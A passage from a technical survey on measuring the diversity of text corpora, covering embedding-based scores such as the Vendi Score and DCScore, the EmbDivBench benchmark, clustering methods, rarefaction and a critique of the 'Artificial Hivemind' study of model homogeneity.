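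Limbeck, Andreeva and colleagues argue in *Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations* that adding a duplicate should leave diversity unchanged and that adding a new item should never lower it. The Vendi Score breaks both rules. Two unrelated texts score 2, but adding a second copy of one lowers the score to 1.89. Their alternative sums *magnitude*, an effective number of points, over many distance scales, and they show that it obeys both rules. For a training corpus, however, the drop to 1.89 seems right. A model trains on every copy, so copies affect what it learns. A score that ignored them would rate a corpus of one text repeated a thousand times and two others as highly as a corpus with one copy of each.

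No practical diversity score may be able to have every desirable property. In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) set out three requirements. Roughly, diversity should rise when items move apart (monotonicity), rise when a new item replaces a duplicate (uniqueness), and not jump after a tiny change (continuity). They found that no existing measure meets all three. They constructed two that do, but computing either is NP-hard, which in practice rules out large datasets.

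### DCScore, volumes, trees and graph entropy

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, treat diversity as a classification problem. Each text is its own class, and the question is how easily a classifier that uses only the similarities could assign each text to itself. With *Kᵢⱼ* as the similarity of texts *i* and *j*, the probability of assigning text *i* to class *j* is

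*Pᵢⱼ* = exp(*Kᵢⱼ*/τ) / Σₖ exp(*Kᵢₖ*/τ),

and *DCScore* is the sum of the probabilities of a correct assignment, Σ *Pᵢᵢ*. The temperature τ controls how much a small difference in similarity matters.

Zhu and colleagues present DCScore as an effective number that equals *n* when all *n* texts are distinct. With cosine similarity, whether the score reaches *n* depends on τ. Four texts with no similarity at all score only 1.90 at τ = 1 and almost exactly 4 at τ = 0.1. But in the paper's sensitivity tests, a lower τ weakened the correlation between the score and known diversity, and sometimes made it negative. DCScore with cosine similarity is therefore better for ranking corpora than for counting the distinct texts in each.

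The evidence that DCScore captures meaning is also limited. Zhu and colleagues had two Llama 2 models write datasets at 21 settings of the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, and checked whether the scores rose with it. DCScore's rank correlations with temperature were between 0.978 and 0.997, but the Vendi Score's were between 0.982 and 0.996, and those of distinct-n, which only counts n-grams, never fell below 0.970. Since counting n-grams does this well, the test can't show that a score captures meaning. DCScore's agreement with three human raters was lower, between 0.79 and 0.90. It was weakest where many texts began identically, because the raters skipped the shared opening and DCScore did not.

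Three other measures recur in the literature:

- The *log-determinant* is the logarithm of the determinant of *K*, and it reflects the volume that the vectors span. Similar texts span little volume, and one exact duplicate reduces the volume to zero, so in practice people add a small constant to the diagonal of *K*.
- *Spanning-tree dispersion* connects all the texts into a single network with the least possible total distance, then reports that total. Near-duplicates add almost nothing to it.
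- *Graph entropy* takes each text's distances to all the others, divides them by their sum so that they form a set of shares, computes the entropy of the shares and adds up the results over all texts. It is high when a text's distances to the others are all about equal.

The scores for the heirloom corpora, with the same assumed similarities as before, are:

| Measure | Corpus A (*s* = 0.5) | Corpus B (*s* = 0.8) |
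|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Rao's quadratic entropy | 0.375 | 0.15 |
| Vendi Score | 2.93 | 1.80 |
| DCScore, τ = 1 | 1.42 | 1.16 |
| DCScore, τ = 0.1 | 3.92 | 2.84 |
| Log-determinant | −1.16 | −3.60 |
| Spanning-tree dispersion | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Graph entropy | 4.39 | 4.39 |

Graph entropy doesn't distinguish the two, because dividing by the sum removes the overall scale. If every distance in a corpus shrank by half, its graph entropy would stay the same.

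### EmbDivBench

Su and colleagues built a benchmark, EmbDivBench, to test which measures respond to real differences in diversity. It covers 21 measures in four families. Distance-based measures summarise the distances between embeddings. Geometry-based measures, such as the log-determinant, describe the size or shape of the cloud of embeddings. Distribution-based measures, such as the Vendi Score and DCScore, describe how the embeddings are distributed, often using an entropy. Graph-based measures first connect the texts into a network.

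Each test consists of five datasets of 10,000 items that differ in one component of diversity:

- For *variety*, the number of categories rises from 10 to 50 in steps of 10.
- For *balance*, there are always 50 categories, but their shares range from equal to very unequal. In the most unequal dataset, one category has half of the items and the next four have 30 percent, which is an effective number of about 9.
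- For *disparity*, 50 equally large categories belong to 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 broader groups. Categories in the same group are close together, so more groups means more distance between categories.

The benchmark has two tiers. The simulated tier consists of random points in 384 dimensions, arranged in clusters within larger clusters. The natural tier consists of English Wikipedia sentences of 100 to 300 characters, embedded with all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Its categories are Wikipedia topics, and its groups are broader subject domains. The measures receive the vectors but not the category labels. Su and colleagues repeated each test with five random seeds and calculated the rank correlation between the true order of the five datasets and the order each measure gave. A perfect order gives a correlation of 1, and swapping two neighbouring datasets in that order lowers it to 0.9.

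On the simulated data, six measures averaged at least 0.9 on all three components and varied little between seeds. On Wikipedia sentences, none did. The best measure in each family had the following mean correlation over the three components:

| Family | Best measure on natural text | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Graph-based | Graph entropy | 0.88 |
| Geometry-based | Cluster inertia | 0.85 |
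| Distance-based | Chamfer distance | 0.82 |
| Distribution-based | Vendi Score | 0.77 |

*Cluster inertia* sorts the texts into 200 clusters and adds up their squared distances from the cluster centres. *Chamfer distance* is the average distance from a text to its nearest neighbour. *Mean pairwise distance*, the most widely used of the 21 measures, did well on the simulated points, but its average correlation fell by about half on real text. Su and colleagues advise against using it.

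Su and colleagues found no measure in either tier that isolated one component, with a correlation of at least 0.9 on that component and no more than 0.2, in either direction, on the other two. So a developer can't tell from a rise in the Vendi Score or graph entropy whether the corpus has new topics, a more even spread of texts across topics, or topics that are further apart. Disparity was the hardest component to measure. The log-determinant, for example, ranked disparity perfectly on simulated points but had a correlation with it of only 0.24 on Wikipedia.

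They recommend graph entropy if no single component matters most, followed by the Vendi Score. For variety, they suggest Chamfer distance or spanning-tree dispersion, and for balance, graph entropy. They also suggest spanning-tree dispersion for disparity, but describe it as the best available option for that purpose, not a reliable one.

This ranking overstates the case for using graph entropy on alignment corpora. The benchmark tests only whether a score puts datasets in the right order, and its datasets all consist of separate clusters. Homogenization could instead pull every text in a corpus toward a common centre, and graph entropy would hardly change if the relative distances stayed the same. Its values are also hard to interpret. As the *emb-diversity* test went from one kind of text to four, graph entropy went from 6,898.4 to 6,897.5, 6,900.9 and 6,902.2, close to the maximum of 6,906.8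 for 1,000 texts. It fell slightly when research abstracts were added to the news. The Vendi Score rose at each step, from 90 to 138, 179 and 203. It seems the safer default for comparing a corpus with a baseline, despite ranking lower in the benchmark.

The benchmark also uses topics as a stand-in for meaning, so it tests diversity of subject matter. Two sentences that take opposite sides on parliamentary reform would fall in the same category. One of the researchers checked 750 sentences and judged that 17.9 percent were not about their assigned topic. For instance, a sentence about where Gerhard Fisher studied electronics was under "Prisons" because he invented a metal detector that prisons use. This noise was similar at all levels, so it probably doesn't change the order of the datasets much. The benchmark contains only single English sentences, whereas alignment corpora contain whole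 conversations and reports.

### The embedding model decides what is measured

An embedding reflects whatever its training rewarded. In the *emb-diversity* paper, Su and colleagues compared 826 essays by people with 826 by language models on the same questions, using one embedding model that represents meaning and another that its developers trained to represent style and ignore content.

| | Human essays | Model essays |
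|---|---|---|
| Vendi Score, meaning | 89.0 | 83.8 |
| Mean pairwise distance, meaning | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| Vendi Score, style | 3.3 | 1.57 |
| Mean pairwise distance, style | 0.348 | 0.089 |

The two sets are almost equally diverse in meaning, but the essays by language models are far more uniform in style. Someone who used only one of the two embedding models could therefore report that language models write about as diversely as people do, or much less diversely, and either report would be correct for the property measured. The figures for meaning and style can't be compared, since each embedding model has its own scale. The essays also answered the same questions, which by itself makes the two sets similar in meaning.

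EmbDivBench also covers the reverse case, in which Su and colleagues replaced MiniLM with the style model and the measures could no longer put the Wikipedia datasets in order. This was expected, since those datasets differ in topic, but it shows that even a good formula cannot recover information the vectors don't contain. If an embedding model places "You should tell her the truth now" next to "You should never tell her the truth", all 21 measures will treat the two as near-duplicates.

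Embedding models trained for the same purpose can also give different results. Mean pairwise distance did badly on variety and balance with MiniLM and reasonably on both with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a much larger model. It did well on balance but badly on variety with a third model, E5. Graph entropy's correlation on disparity was 0.80 with MiniLM and 0.50 with Qwen3. A ranking of measures from one embedding model may therefore not hold for another, and a claim about a corpus is more convincing if it holds with two or three models.

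### Uneven embedding spaces

In many embedding models, all vectors point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. This is called *anisotropy*. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) reports the average cosine similarity of 2,000 randomly sampled vectors from each of several models. The average was 0.06 for word2vec (an older model with a fixed vector for each word), 0.82 for BERT, and 0.997 for GPT-2.

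A similarity of 0.8 can indicate a close paraphrase in one embedding model and no particular relationship in another. This can greatly affect diversity scores. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of research papers on transportation, found a median similarity of 0.833 between arbitrary pairs of papers. Four papers with that similarity between every pair would have a Vendi Score of only 1.67, however different their subjects were.

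One remedy is to subtract the average vector of the corpus and remove the direction in which the vectors vary most. The transportation study did this and also rescaled each dimension, which gave a median of −0.010. *Whitening* goes further and equalises the spread in all directions. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) found that removing a single direction gave small but reliable improvements for models with a strong shared direction, but full whitening made every tested model worse.

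Corrections calculated from the corpus being measured can also hide homogenization. If all the texts in a corpus resemble each other, the average vector includes what they share, so subtracting it removes the similarity the developer wants to detect. Whitening a corpus by its own statistics would push its Vendi Score close to the maximum, whatever the corpus contained. It is safer to calculate any correction once, on a large and varied reference set, and apply it unchanged to each corpus.

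### What the measures cost to compute

Most of these measures compare every pair of texts, as Self-BLEU does. A corpus of 10,000 texts has about 50 million pairs, and one of 100,000 has about 5 billion. Su and colleagues timed the measures on 10,000 texts that had already been embedded as vectors of 384 numbers. Mean pairwise distance took about 9.6 seconds, and the other times can be calculated from that figure and the measures' relative running times.

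| Measure | Relative cost | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Vendi Score | 0.03 | 0.3 seconds |
| DCScore | 0.16 | 1.5 seconds |
| Log-determinant | 0.55 | 5 seconds |
| Mean pairwise distance | 1 | 9.6 seconds |
| Graph entropy | 1.13 | 11 seconds |
| Spanning-tree dispersion | 3.49 | 34 seconds |
| Area under the magnitude function | 108.8 | 17 minutes |

Finding the eigenvalues of an *n* × *n* table takes time proportional to *n*³, but Friedman and Dieng compute the Vendi Score faster when the similarity is a cosine or another inner product. The nonzero eigenvalues of *K*/*n* are then the same as those of a much smaller *d* × *d* matrix, where *d* is the number of entries in each vector. The time is proportional to *d*²*n*, so doubling the corpus only doubles it. The speedup is smaller for long vectors, such as Qwen3's, which have 4,096 entries. The score also can't exceed *d*, so with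 MiniLM even a million unrelated texts would have an effective number of at most 384.

DCScore is meant for cases where this shortcut is unavailable. It replaces the eigenvalues with the classification step described above, which takes time proportional to *n*² once the similarities are known. Zhu and colleagues timed both scores on up to 64,000 texts. With a radial basis function, which makes similarity fall along a curve as distance grows, DCScore took 117 seconds and the Vendi Score took 449. With a plain inner product, the similarity function most people use, DCScore took 112 seconds and the Vendi Score took 76.

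With a large corpus, memory can run out before computing time becomes a problem. A full table of similarities for 100,000 texts has 10 billion entries, or about 40 gigabytes at four bytes each, and many programs need several copies. In the tests for *emb-diversity*, DCScore and spanning-tree dispersion both failed at that size on a machine with 200 gigabytes of memory. The set of Dispatch documents that passed the judge is nearly that large, at 94,733. A developer can score random samples instead, but the samples must all be the same size because graph entropy and spanning-tree dispersion are sums that grow with the number of texts.

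## Grouping texts by meaning and counting the groups

Sorting the texts in a corpus into groups shows which ones are alike, which a score for spread doesn't. The groups can then serve as the categories in the effective-number formula. The hard part is deciding when two texts belong in the same group.

### Clustering vectors

*K-means* starts with *k* centres in embedding space. It assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats until nothing changes. This reduces the sum of squared distances between texts and their centres. Because the developer chooses *k* beforehand, the sizes and contents of the groups can be evidence of diversity, but the number of groups can't.

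*Agglomerative clustering* starts with every text in its own group and keeps merging the two closest groups until none are within a chosen threshold of each other. Here the number of groups is a result, but it depends on the threshold. Take four answers to the heirloom question:

1. "Tell her the truth today."
2. "You should tell her the truth now."
3. "You should never tell her the truth."
4. "I would come clean with my sister."

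Suppose an embedding model places 2 and 3 at a distance of 0.10 because they share most of their words, 1 and 2 at 0.15, 1 and 3 at 0.20, and answer 4 at 0.40 from each of the others. If the distance between two groups is that between their closest members, the results are:

| Threshold | Groups | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 4 |
| 0.12 | {1}, {2, 3}, {4} | 3 |
| 0.20 | {1, 2, 3}, {4} | 2 |
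| 0.50 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1 |

Depending on the threshold, the count can be anything from 1 to 4. At 0.20 it is 2, which happens to match the number of verdicts on whether to tell the sister, but the one answer against telling her is grouped with two answers in favor. No threshold groups the answers by verdict, which would give {1, 2, 4} and {3}.

*Density-based clustering* groups texts that are crowded together and leaves the rest ungrouped, as "noise". DBSCAN, a common algorithm of this kind, needs a radius and a minimum number of texts. With a radius of 0.20 and a minimum of three, it would put answers 1 to 3 in one group and treat answer 4 as noise. Texts with rare positions can easily end up as noise, so a developer who included a few dissenting texts on purpose should read the noise before discarding it.

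With any of these methods, a study should report each group's share of the texts as well as the number of groups. A hundred texts split 50–50 and a hundred split 99–1 both form two groups, but their effective numbers of groups are 2 and 1.06.

### Comparing the texts directly

Another approach is to have a model read two texts and decide whether they mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. They wanted to detect invented answers, on the theory that a model making something up will give different answers when the question is repeated. They sampled ten answers per question, grouped them and computed the entropy of the group shares. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, a wrong answer had a higher entropy than a right one 79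 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for entropy based on the probability of the exact wording.

Mutual implication can be too strict, however. One model dated the launch of a broadcaster's digital service to 1998 in some answers and to 1 October 1998 in others. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put these answers in two groups. Farquhar and colleagues comment that the difference probably didn't matter for that question but would for others. Likewise, "Tell her the truth today" would be grouped separately from the same advice with no time given. Long texts are harder to group because they may agree on some points and differ on others. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each text into factual claims and tested the claims one at a time.

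*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser criterion called *functional equivalence*. Two answers count as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story retold with new character names counts as the same story. The team labelled 1,100 pairs of model answers by this criterion and trained a small language model, DeBERTa, on 1,000 of them. The trained model compares each new answer with a random member of each existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new one if none does.

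The main text reports that the classifier agreed with the human labels on 79 percent of the 100 held-out test pairs, but an appendix gives 71 percent. Both report an F1 score, which combines false matches and missed matches, of 0.811. The 79 percent is probably right, because 45 correct matches and 21 errors give an F1 of 90/111 = 0.811, while no whole number of correct matches gives 0.811 with 29 errors. With only 100 pairs, the margin of error is about eight points either way. A later classifier for mathematical solutions, described in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), reached 89 percent on 200 examples.

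Errors of this size could distort the counts badly. If every comparison had an independent 21 percent chance of being wrong, ten equivalent answers would form about 2.1 groups on average, and ten entirely different answers about 5.4. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested averaged between 1.76 and 6.74 groups per ten answers, which extends past both ends of that range, so the errors can't be spread evenly. They are probably concentrated in borderline pairs.

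Most of the twenty models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, produced few groups. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 groups and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76, while the very small Llama 3.2 1B had the highest average. In the paper's examples, GPT-4o recommends the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid all five times when asked for the best car to get in 2023, whereas eight people name eight different cars. Three models roughly matched the diversity of the human writers when each could see its earlier answers and had to give a different one. This suggests that a model used to generate a corpus can produce more varied judgments than repeated sampling from one prompt would show.

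### Letting a language model choose the categories

Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024), in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, have a language model decide what to group by as well as do the grouping. Their method, LLM Cluster-agent, has four steps:

1. The model reads five random texts from the corpus and proposes three to five attributes, such as subject domain, and three to five scales from 1 to 5, such as density of terminology. It does this 100 times with different texts.
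2. The model merges the most frequent proposals into one list of criteria.
3. The model reads ten random texts, sorts them into groups by these criteria and gives a reason for each group. A second prompt has it check the groups and reject any that don't hold together.
4. The third step is repeated 5,000 times with new texts.

With *Cᵢ* as the number of groups in batch *i*, *Sᵢ* as the number of texts per group and *N* as the number of batches, the score is

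*D* = (1/*N*) Σ *Cᵢ*/*Sᵢ*.

If ten texts form five groups, the average group has two texts and the batch scores 5/2 = 2.5. Ten unrelated texts score 10, and ten texts in a single group score 0.1. A typical score in the paper is about 4, or roughly six groups per batch.

This score isn't an effective number, because it ignores how evenly the texts in a batch are divided among groups. Ten texts split five and five score 2/5 = 0.4, and so do ten texts split nine and one. The method also never matches groups across batches, so it can't count the groups in the whole corpus. The program may not compute exactly the published formula. The paper reports a score of 5.12 for batches of five texts, but under the formula five groups of one text each would score only 5.

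Chen and colleagues tested the score by training models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 34 billion tokens of real text plus various synthetic sets. They measured average accuracy on eight benchmarks of common sense and language understanding, both before and after fine-tuning on instructions. Across the synthetic sets, higher scores correlated with higher accuracy. K-means with 10,000 clusters was a worse measure, giving lower diversity scores to sets built from 300,000 topics than to sets built from 100,000.

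The evidence that diversity caused the improvement is weaker. With 20 texts per topic, tripling the number of topics raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.2 points. But it also tripled the amount of synthetic text, and the team repeated the smaller sets more often to bring every set to 4.5 billion tokens. A fairer comparison uses two sets of similar size, one with 30 texts on each of 100,000 topics (1.48 billion tokens) and the other with 10 texts on each of 300,000 topics (1.74 billion).

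| Average accuracy (percent) | 100,000 topics | 300,000 topics |
|---|---|---|
| 350M model | 50.50 | 50.65 |
| 350M model, fine-tuned | 51.96 | 52.38 |
| 1.4B model | 55.06 | 55.30 |
| 1.4B model, fine-tuned | 58.20 | 58.03 |

Most of the advantage disappears, which suggests that much of it came from having more text.

Varying the prompts had a clearer effect. After fine-tuning, the larger model's accuracy was 59.88 with prompts that gave only a topic, 60.97 with several writing styles, and 61.32 with personas as the intended readers. Accuracy fell to 60.59 when the generator could combine several topics, and the diversity score also fell.

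One experiment, run only on the smaller model, tested mixed generators. A mixture of texts from GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B had a slightly higher diversity score than GPT-4o's texts alone. Training on the mixture gave an average accuracy of 51.72 percent on eight benchmarks, compared with 51.61 percent for GPT-4o's texts. After fine-tuning, the mixture scored 53.02 percent and GPT-4o's texts 52.85 percent. One of the benchmarks, COPA, has only 100 questions, so one more correct answer on it raises the average by 0.125 points, which is more than the 0.11-point gap before fine-tuning. The benchmarks also don't test conduct or values, so a developer of an alignment corpus can't conclude much from them about mixing generators.

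### Why larger samples contain more groups

Suppose a generator gives 50 different kinds of answer, all equally often. Ten texts will contain 9.1 kinds on average, 50 texts 31.8 and 200 texts 49.1. These figures come from the formula used earlier for different words, which *The Statistical Compass* (2026) applies to unobserved animal species. Ecologists have long had to deal with this effect of sample size, though Gotelli and Colwell complain in *Quantifying biodiversity* that ecologists haven't always taken it into account.

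The remedy of equal-size samples, which made word counts comparable, also works for groups. *Rarefaction* averages the number of groups over many random subsamples of the larger collection, each as big as the smaller one. The average can also be calculated exactly. If *N* texts include *Nᵢ* in group *i*, a random subsample of *m* texts contains

expected groups = Σ [1 − C(*N* − *Nᵢ*, *m*)/C(*N*, *m*)],

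where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that the subsample misses group *i* entirely.

Suppose generator X wrote ten answers that form groups of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and generator Y wrote four that form groups of 2, 1 and 1. There are 210 ways to choose four of X's ten answers. Five of these miss the group of 5, 35 miss the group of 3, and 126 miss any given group of 1. The expected number of groups among four of X's answers is 0.98 + 0.83 + 0.40 + 0.40 = 2.61. Y's four answers form three groups, so Y's answers are more varied than X's at equal sample size, even though X has more groups in total.

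Entropy should also be compared on samples of equal size. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) averages the entropy of 50 random draws from each run, all with the same number of words. This greatly weakened the link between entropy and the amount of text in a run. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* reports that the number of groups depends strongly on sample size, Shannon diversity depends on it moderately, and Simpson diversity, which reflects the chance that two random items share a group, depends on it weakly. A developer who can't equalise sample sizes should therefore rely less on the number of groups.

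Rarefaction can't reveal groups that never appeared in the sample. A curve of expected groups against subsample size always ends at the observed count, because the largest subsample is the whole sample. *Orthographic depth at two scales, with English also matched for lexicon size* (2026), a study of spelling systems, warns that its curves therefore can't establish that nothing remains to be found. If 1 percent of a generator's answers take an unusual position, a sample of 100 answers has a 37 percent chance of missing it.

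Other formulas estimate the number of unseen groups from the number of rare ones. If *k* groups appear in *n* texts and *f*₁ of them contain only one text, the Good–Turing estimate of the total number of groups is *kn*/(*n* − *f*₁). *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) used a modified version to correct the entropy of ten sampled answers. In all 20 combinations of model and dataset, the corrected value was closer to the entropy of 100 answers than the uncorrected value was.

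*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applies a different estimate to fragments of prompts: *k* + *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1)/(2(*f*₂ + 1)), where *f*₂ is the number of groups with exactly two texts. Both formulas give 5 for generator X. For Y, the first gives 6 and the second gives 3.5, so four answers are plainly too few for a reliable estimate. Even with more data, as Spangher and colleagues point out, such estimates only cover what the same sampling process would eventually find. For a corpus, that means the groups the same generators would produce from the same prompts, so the estimates leave out any position that none of those generators ever takes.

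### How much the groups depend on the labeller

The criterion for a match can change the result more than any sampling error. For the heirloom corpora, a labeller who applied each criterion perfectly would report these counts:

| Two answers match if they … | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| discuss the same problem | 1 | 1 |
| recommend the same action, at any time | 1 | 3 |
| recommend the same action at the same time | 2 | 4 |
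| use the same words | 4 | 4 |

In their own checks, Chen and colleagues also found that the score depends on how the method is set up. On one dataset, the full method gave a score of 3.99, compared with 3.74 without the verification step and 2.67 with criteria written by hand. Replacing GPT-4 as the labelling model changed the score less, to 3.92 with GPT-4o, 3.83 with GPT-3.5 and 3.76 with Llama 3.1. Increasing the batch size from five texts to twenty lowered the score from 5.12 to 3.13. Scores are therefore comparable only if the criteria and batch size are the same.

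The criteria also varied. With 10 rounds of proposals, the top three were clarity of explanation, use of jargon and technicality. With 100 rounds, they were density of terminology, an "interdisciplinary index" and practical impact. Chen and colleagues call the criteria quite consistent once there are enough rounds, and most of them concern how technical a text is. None concerns a position or a value, which is reasonable for textbook passages. For an alignment corpus, however, a score based on similar criteria would miss variation in positions and values, which the developer most wants to measure, so the criteria are worth publishing along with the score.

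These checks compare the method only with variants of itself. Similar scores from GPT-4 and Llama don't show that the two models formed the same groups, and neither check shows that people would have formed them. The labeller may also share the generator's blind spots, because GPT-4o wrote most of the synthetic text in these experiments and GPT-4, a closely related model, grouped it. If both models tend to treat the heirloom question as only about honesty, GPT-4 may group answers that give weight to the sister's feelings with answers that don't. Having people group a random sample of the texts, without seeing the model's groups, would test this directly.

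Grouping by topic is a particular problem for alignment corpora because one group can contain opposite stances. Chen and colleagues' verification prompt gives "they all follow the same topic" as an example of a good reason to accept a group. By that standard, a Charter document and the Coin document written from the same plan belong together, although they follow rival rules. Adding the whole Coin corpus to the Charter corpus might then create no new groups, even though it would double the number of rules the documents endorse. A developer can avoid this by having the labeller write down each text's verdict and then group the verdicts.

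## Choosing a baseline before calling a corpus homogeneous

Suppose a developer embeds a hundred answers to the heirloom question and finds an average cosine similarity of 0.8. The developer can't conclude from this figure alone that the answers are homogeneous. They are all English advice about a sister and a broken object, so they would be fairly similar even if no two recommended the same thing. Corpus B, for example, had four different verdicts at an assumed similarity of 0.8. To interpret the figure, the developer needs a *baseline*, the similarity to expect from answers that are not homogeneous. Statisticians call the full spread of such expected values a *null distribution*.

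At least four baselines are possible, and each answers a different question.

| Compare the answers with … | Question |
|---|---|
| answers to unrelated prompts | Are they more alike than arbitrary texts? |
| answers to the same prompt that express different ideas | Are they more alike than a shared topic and format would make them? |
| human answers to the same prompt | Do models vary less than people? |
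| an earlier corpus made for the same purpose | Has the corpus become less diverse? |

Answers to the same prompt are almost always more alike than arbitrary texts, so finding that they are more alike than answers to unrelated prompts is weak evidence of homogeneity. That comparison was the only baseline for the similarity scores in a prominent study of whether language models all write alike.

### The "Artificial Hivemind" study

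Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how much models' answers vary when a question has no single right answer. They used GPT-4o to search WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, for queries that allow many valid answers. This produced 26,070 queries, and the main experiment used 100 of them. They tested more than 70 models, and the main results cover 25. Each model answered each query 50 times at a fairly random sampling setting, and the team compared the answers using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

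Each model's answers to a given query were often similar. In 79 percent of response pools (one model's 50 answers to one query), the average similarity was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with a Qwen model and 0.81 with GPT-4o, although the three models come from different companies. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "sleek, without compromising" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, and two Qwen models gave an identical motto for a self-help page.

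Different models often converge on similar answers, which Jiang and colleagues call an artificial hivemind. They conclude that developers who combine texts from several models may overestimate how much diversity they gain. They suggest shared training data and contamination with other models' output as possible causes, but don't test either.

The team also collected 31,250 human ratings, but these don't show how much people's own answers would have varied, because the raters only judged the models' answers. Scores from preference models and model judges matched people's average ratings less well when the answers were similar in quality or when the raters disagreed. A judge that consistently prefers one of several equally good answers would narrow a corpus. Some of the weaker match is expected, though, since correlations usually fall when the items differ little in quality.

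### Same prompt, different ideas

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined these results, partly using answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models. Answers to unrelated prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11, and a score of 0.8 was at the 99.95th percentile. But an unrelated pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen, and answers that stay on topic for the same prompt will be more alike than that, whether people or models write them.

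Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured how similar answers to the same prompt are when they express different ideas. To find such answers, they clustered the embeddings for 50 prompts and compared answers from different clusters. For 15 prompts, they had Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, sort 100 answers per prompt by core idea. Clustering is partly circular because it relies on the same embeddings that are used to measure similarity. Sorting by idea avoids this problem but depends on how the model distinguishes ideas.

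| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas by label | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, same model (Jiang and colleagues) | not given | 81% | 61% |

So two answers with different ideas often pass the 0.8 threshold. For example, two metaphors for time can pass even if one compares it to a river and the other to a thief. Some of the original effect remains, since Jiang and colleagues' pairs pass 0.8 about 1.9 times as often as pairs from different clusters and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different labels. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the convergence is real but smaller than the original baseline made it appear.

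Those ratios are rough. The 61 percent comes from a run with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase diversity, and it covers pairs from a single model, whereas the pairs with different ideas come from a pool of 43 models. Part of the difference may therefore arise because responses from the same model resemble each other. Jiang and colleagues describe the 61 percent as a share of response pairs, but their chart appears to show averages over whole pools. If so, the ratios compare averages with individual pairs, and averages vary less.

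The meaning of an average similarity score depends on the baseline. Suppose pairs of answers with the same idea have a similarity of 0.85 and pairs with different ideas have a similarity of 0.70. The average is then 0.70 + 0.15 × (share of pairs with the same idea), so an average of 0.80 means that two thirds of the pairs share an idea. If pairs with the same idea had a similarity of 0.95 instead, the same average would mean that only 40 percent did. A developer has to measure the similarity of both kinds of pairs before using the average to estimate how many share an idea.

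The baseline varies greatly by prompt. Across the 50 prompts, the typical similarity between clusters ranged from 0.26 to 0.90. With a fixed threshold of 0.8, the most constrained prompts would look homogeneous even if every answer had a different idea, and real convergence on the least constrained ones might go unnoticed. Even within a prompt, similarity is only a modest guide to shared ideas. A pair of answers with the same idea had a higher similarity than a pair with different ideas about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

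Models wrote all the answers in this baseline. If they share a style, that style could make different ideas look more alike than they would in human writing. Style alone made almost no difference on unrelated prompts, where pairs from the same model scored 0.111 and pairs from different models scored 0.109. Style might still matter when two answers share a topic, and settling that would require human answers.

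### Metaphors about time

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a chart of 1,250 answers to "Write a metaphor about time". The answers, which came from 25 models, form two groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". However, a chart with two axes leaves out most of what an embedding contains. When Schaeffer and colleagues made similar charts for twelve topics, the two axes captured only 25 to 41 percent of the variance.

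They then checked the content directly. Fifteen models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and Claude Fable 5 recorded what each answer compared time to. It did the same for the answers Jiang and colleagues had shared. An answer can contain several comparisons, so the percentages can add up to more than 100.

| | New answers | Shared original answers |
|---|---|---|
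| Models | 15 | 43 |
| Answers | 750 | 2,150 |
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Second most common | sculptor, 18.4% | thief, 4.5% |
| Weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| Effective number of comparisons | 6.23 | 7.11 |

The answers have one dominant idea and a long tail of rare ones, not two main ideas. Most of the tail comes from answers that list several metaphors. In the new set, five models wrote all 132 of these answers. Among the 617 answers with a single metaphor, 85.1 percent used a river and the effective number was 1.86. In the original set, excluding one model that wrote long brainstorming lists lowers the effective number from 7.11 to 2.05.

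This correction doesn't make the models look more diverse, because two equally common metaphors would have an effective number of 2. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated, but argue that the tail matters for choosing a remedy because it shows that the models can already produce alternatives. In their tests, rewording the prompt raised embedding-based diversity. They dispute Jiang and colleagues' earlier conclusion that developers need to change how they train models. That conclusion relied on the failure of min-p, but on Schaeffer and colleagues' reading, the min-p developers' own data never showed that it increased diversity.

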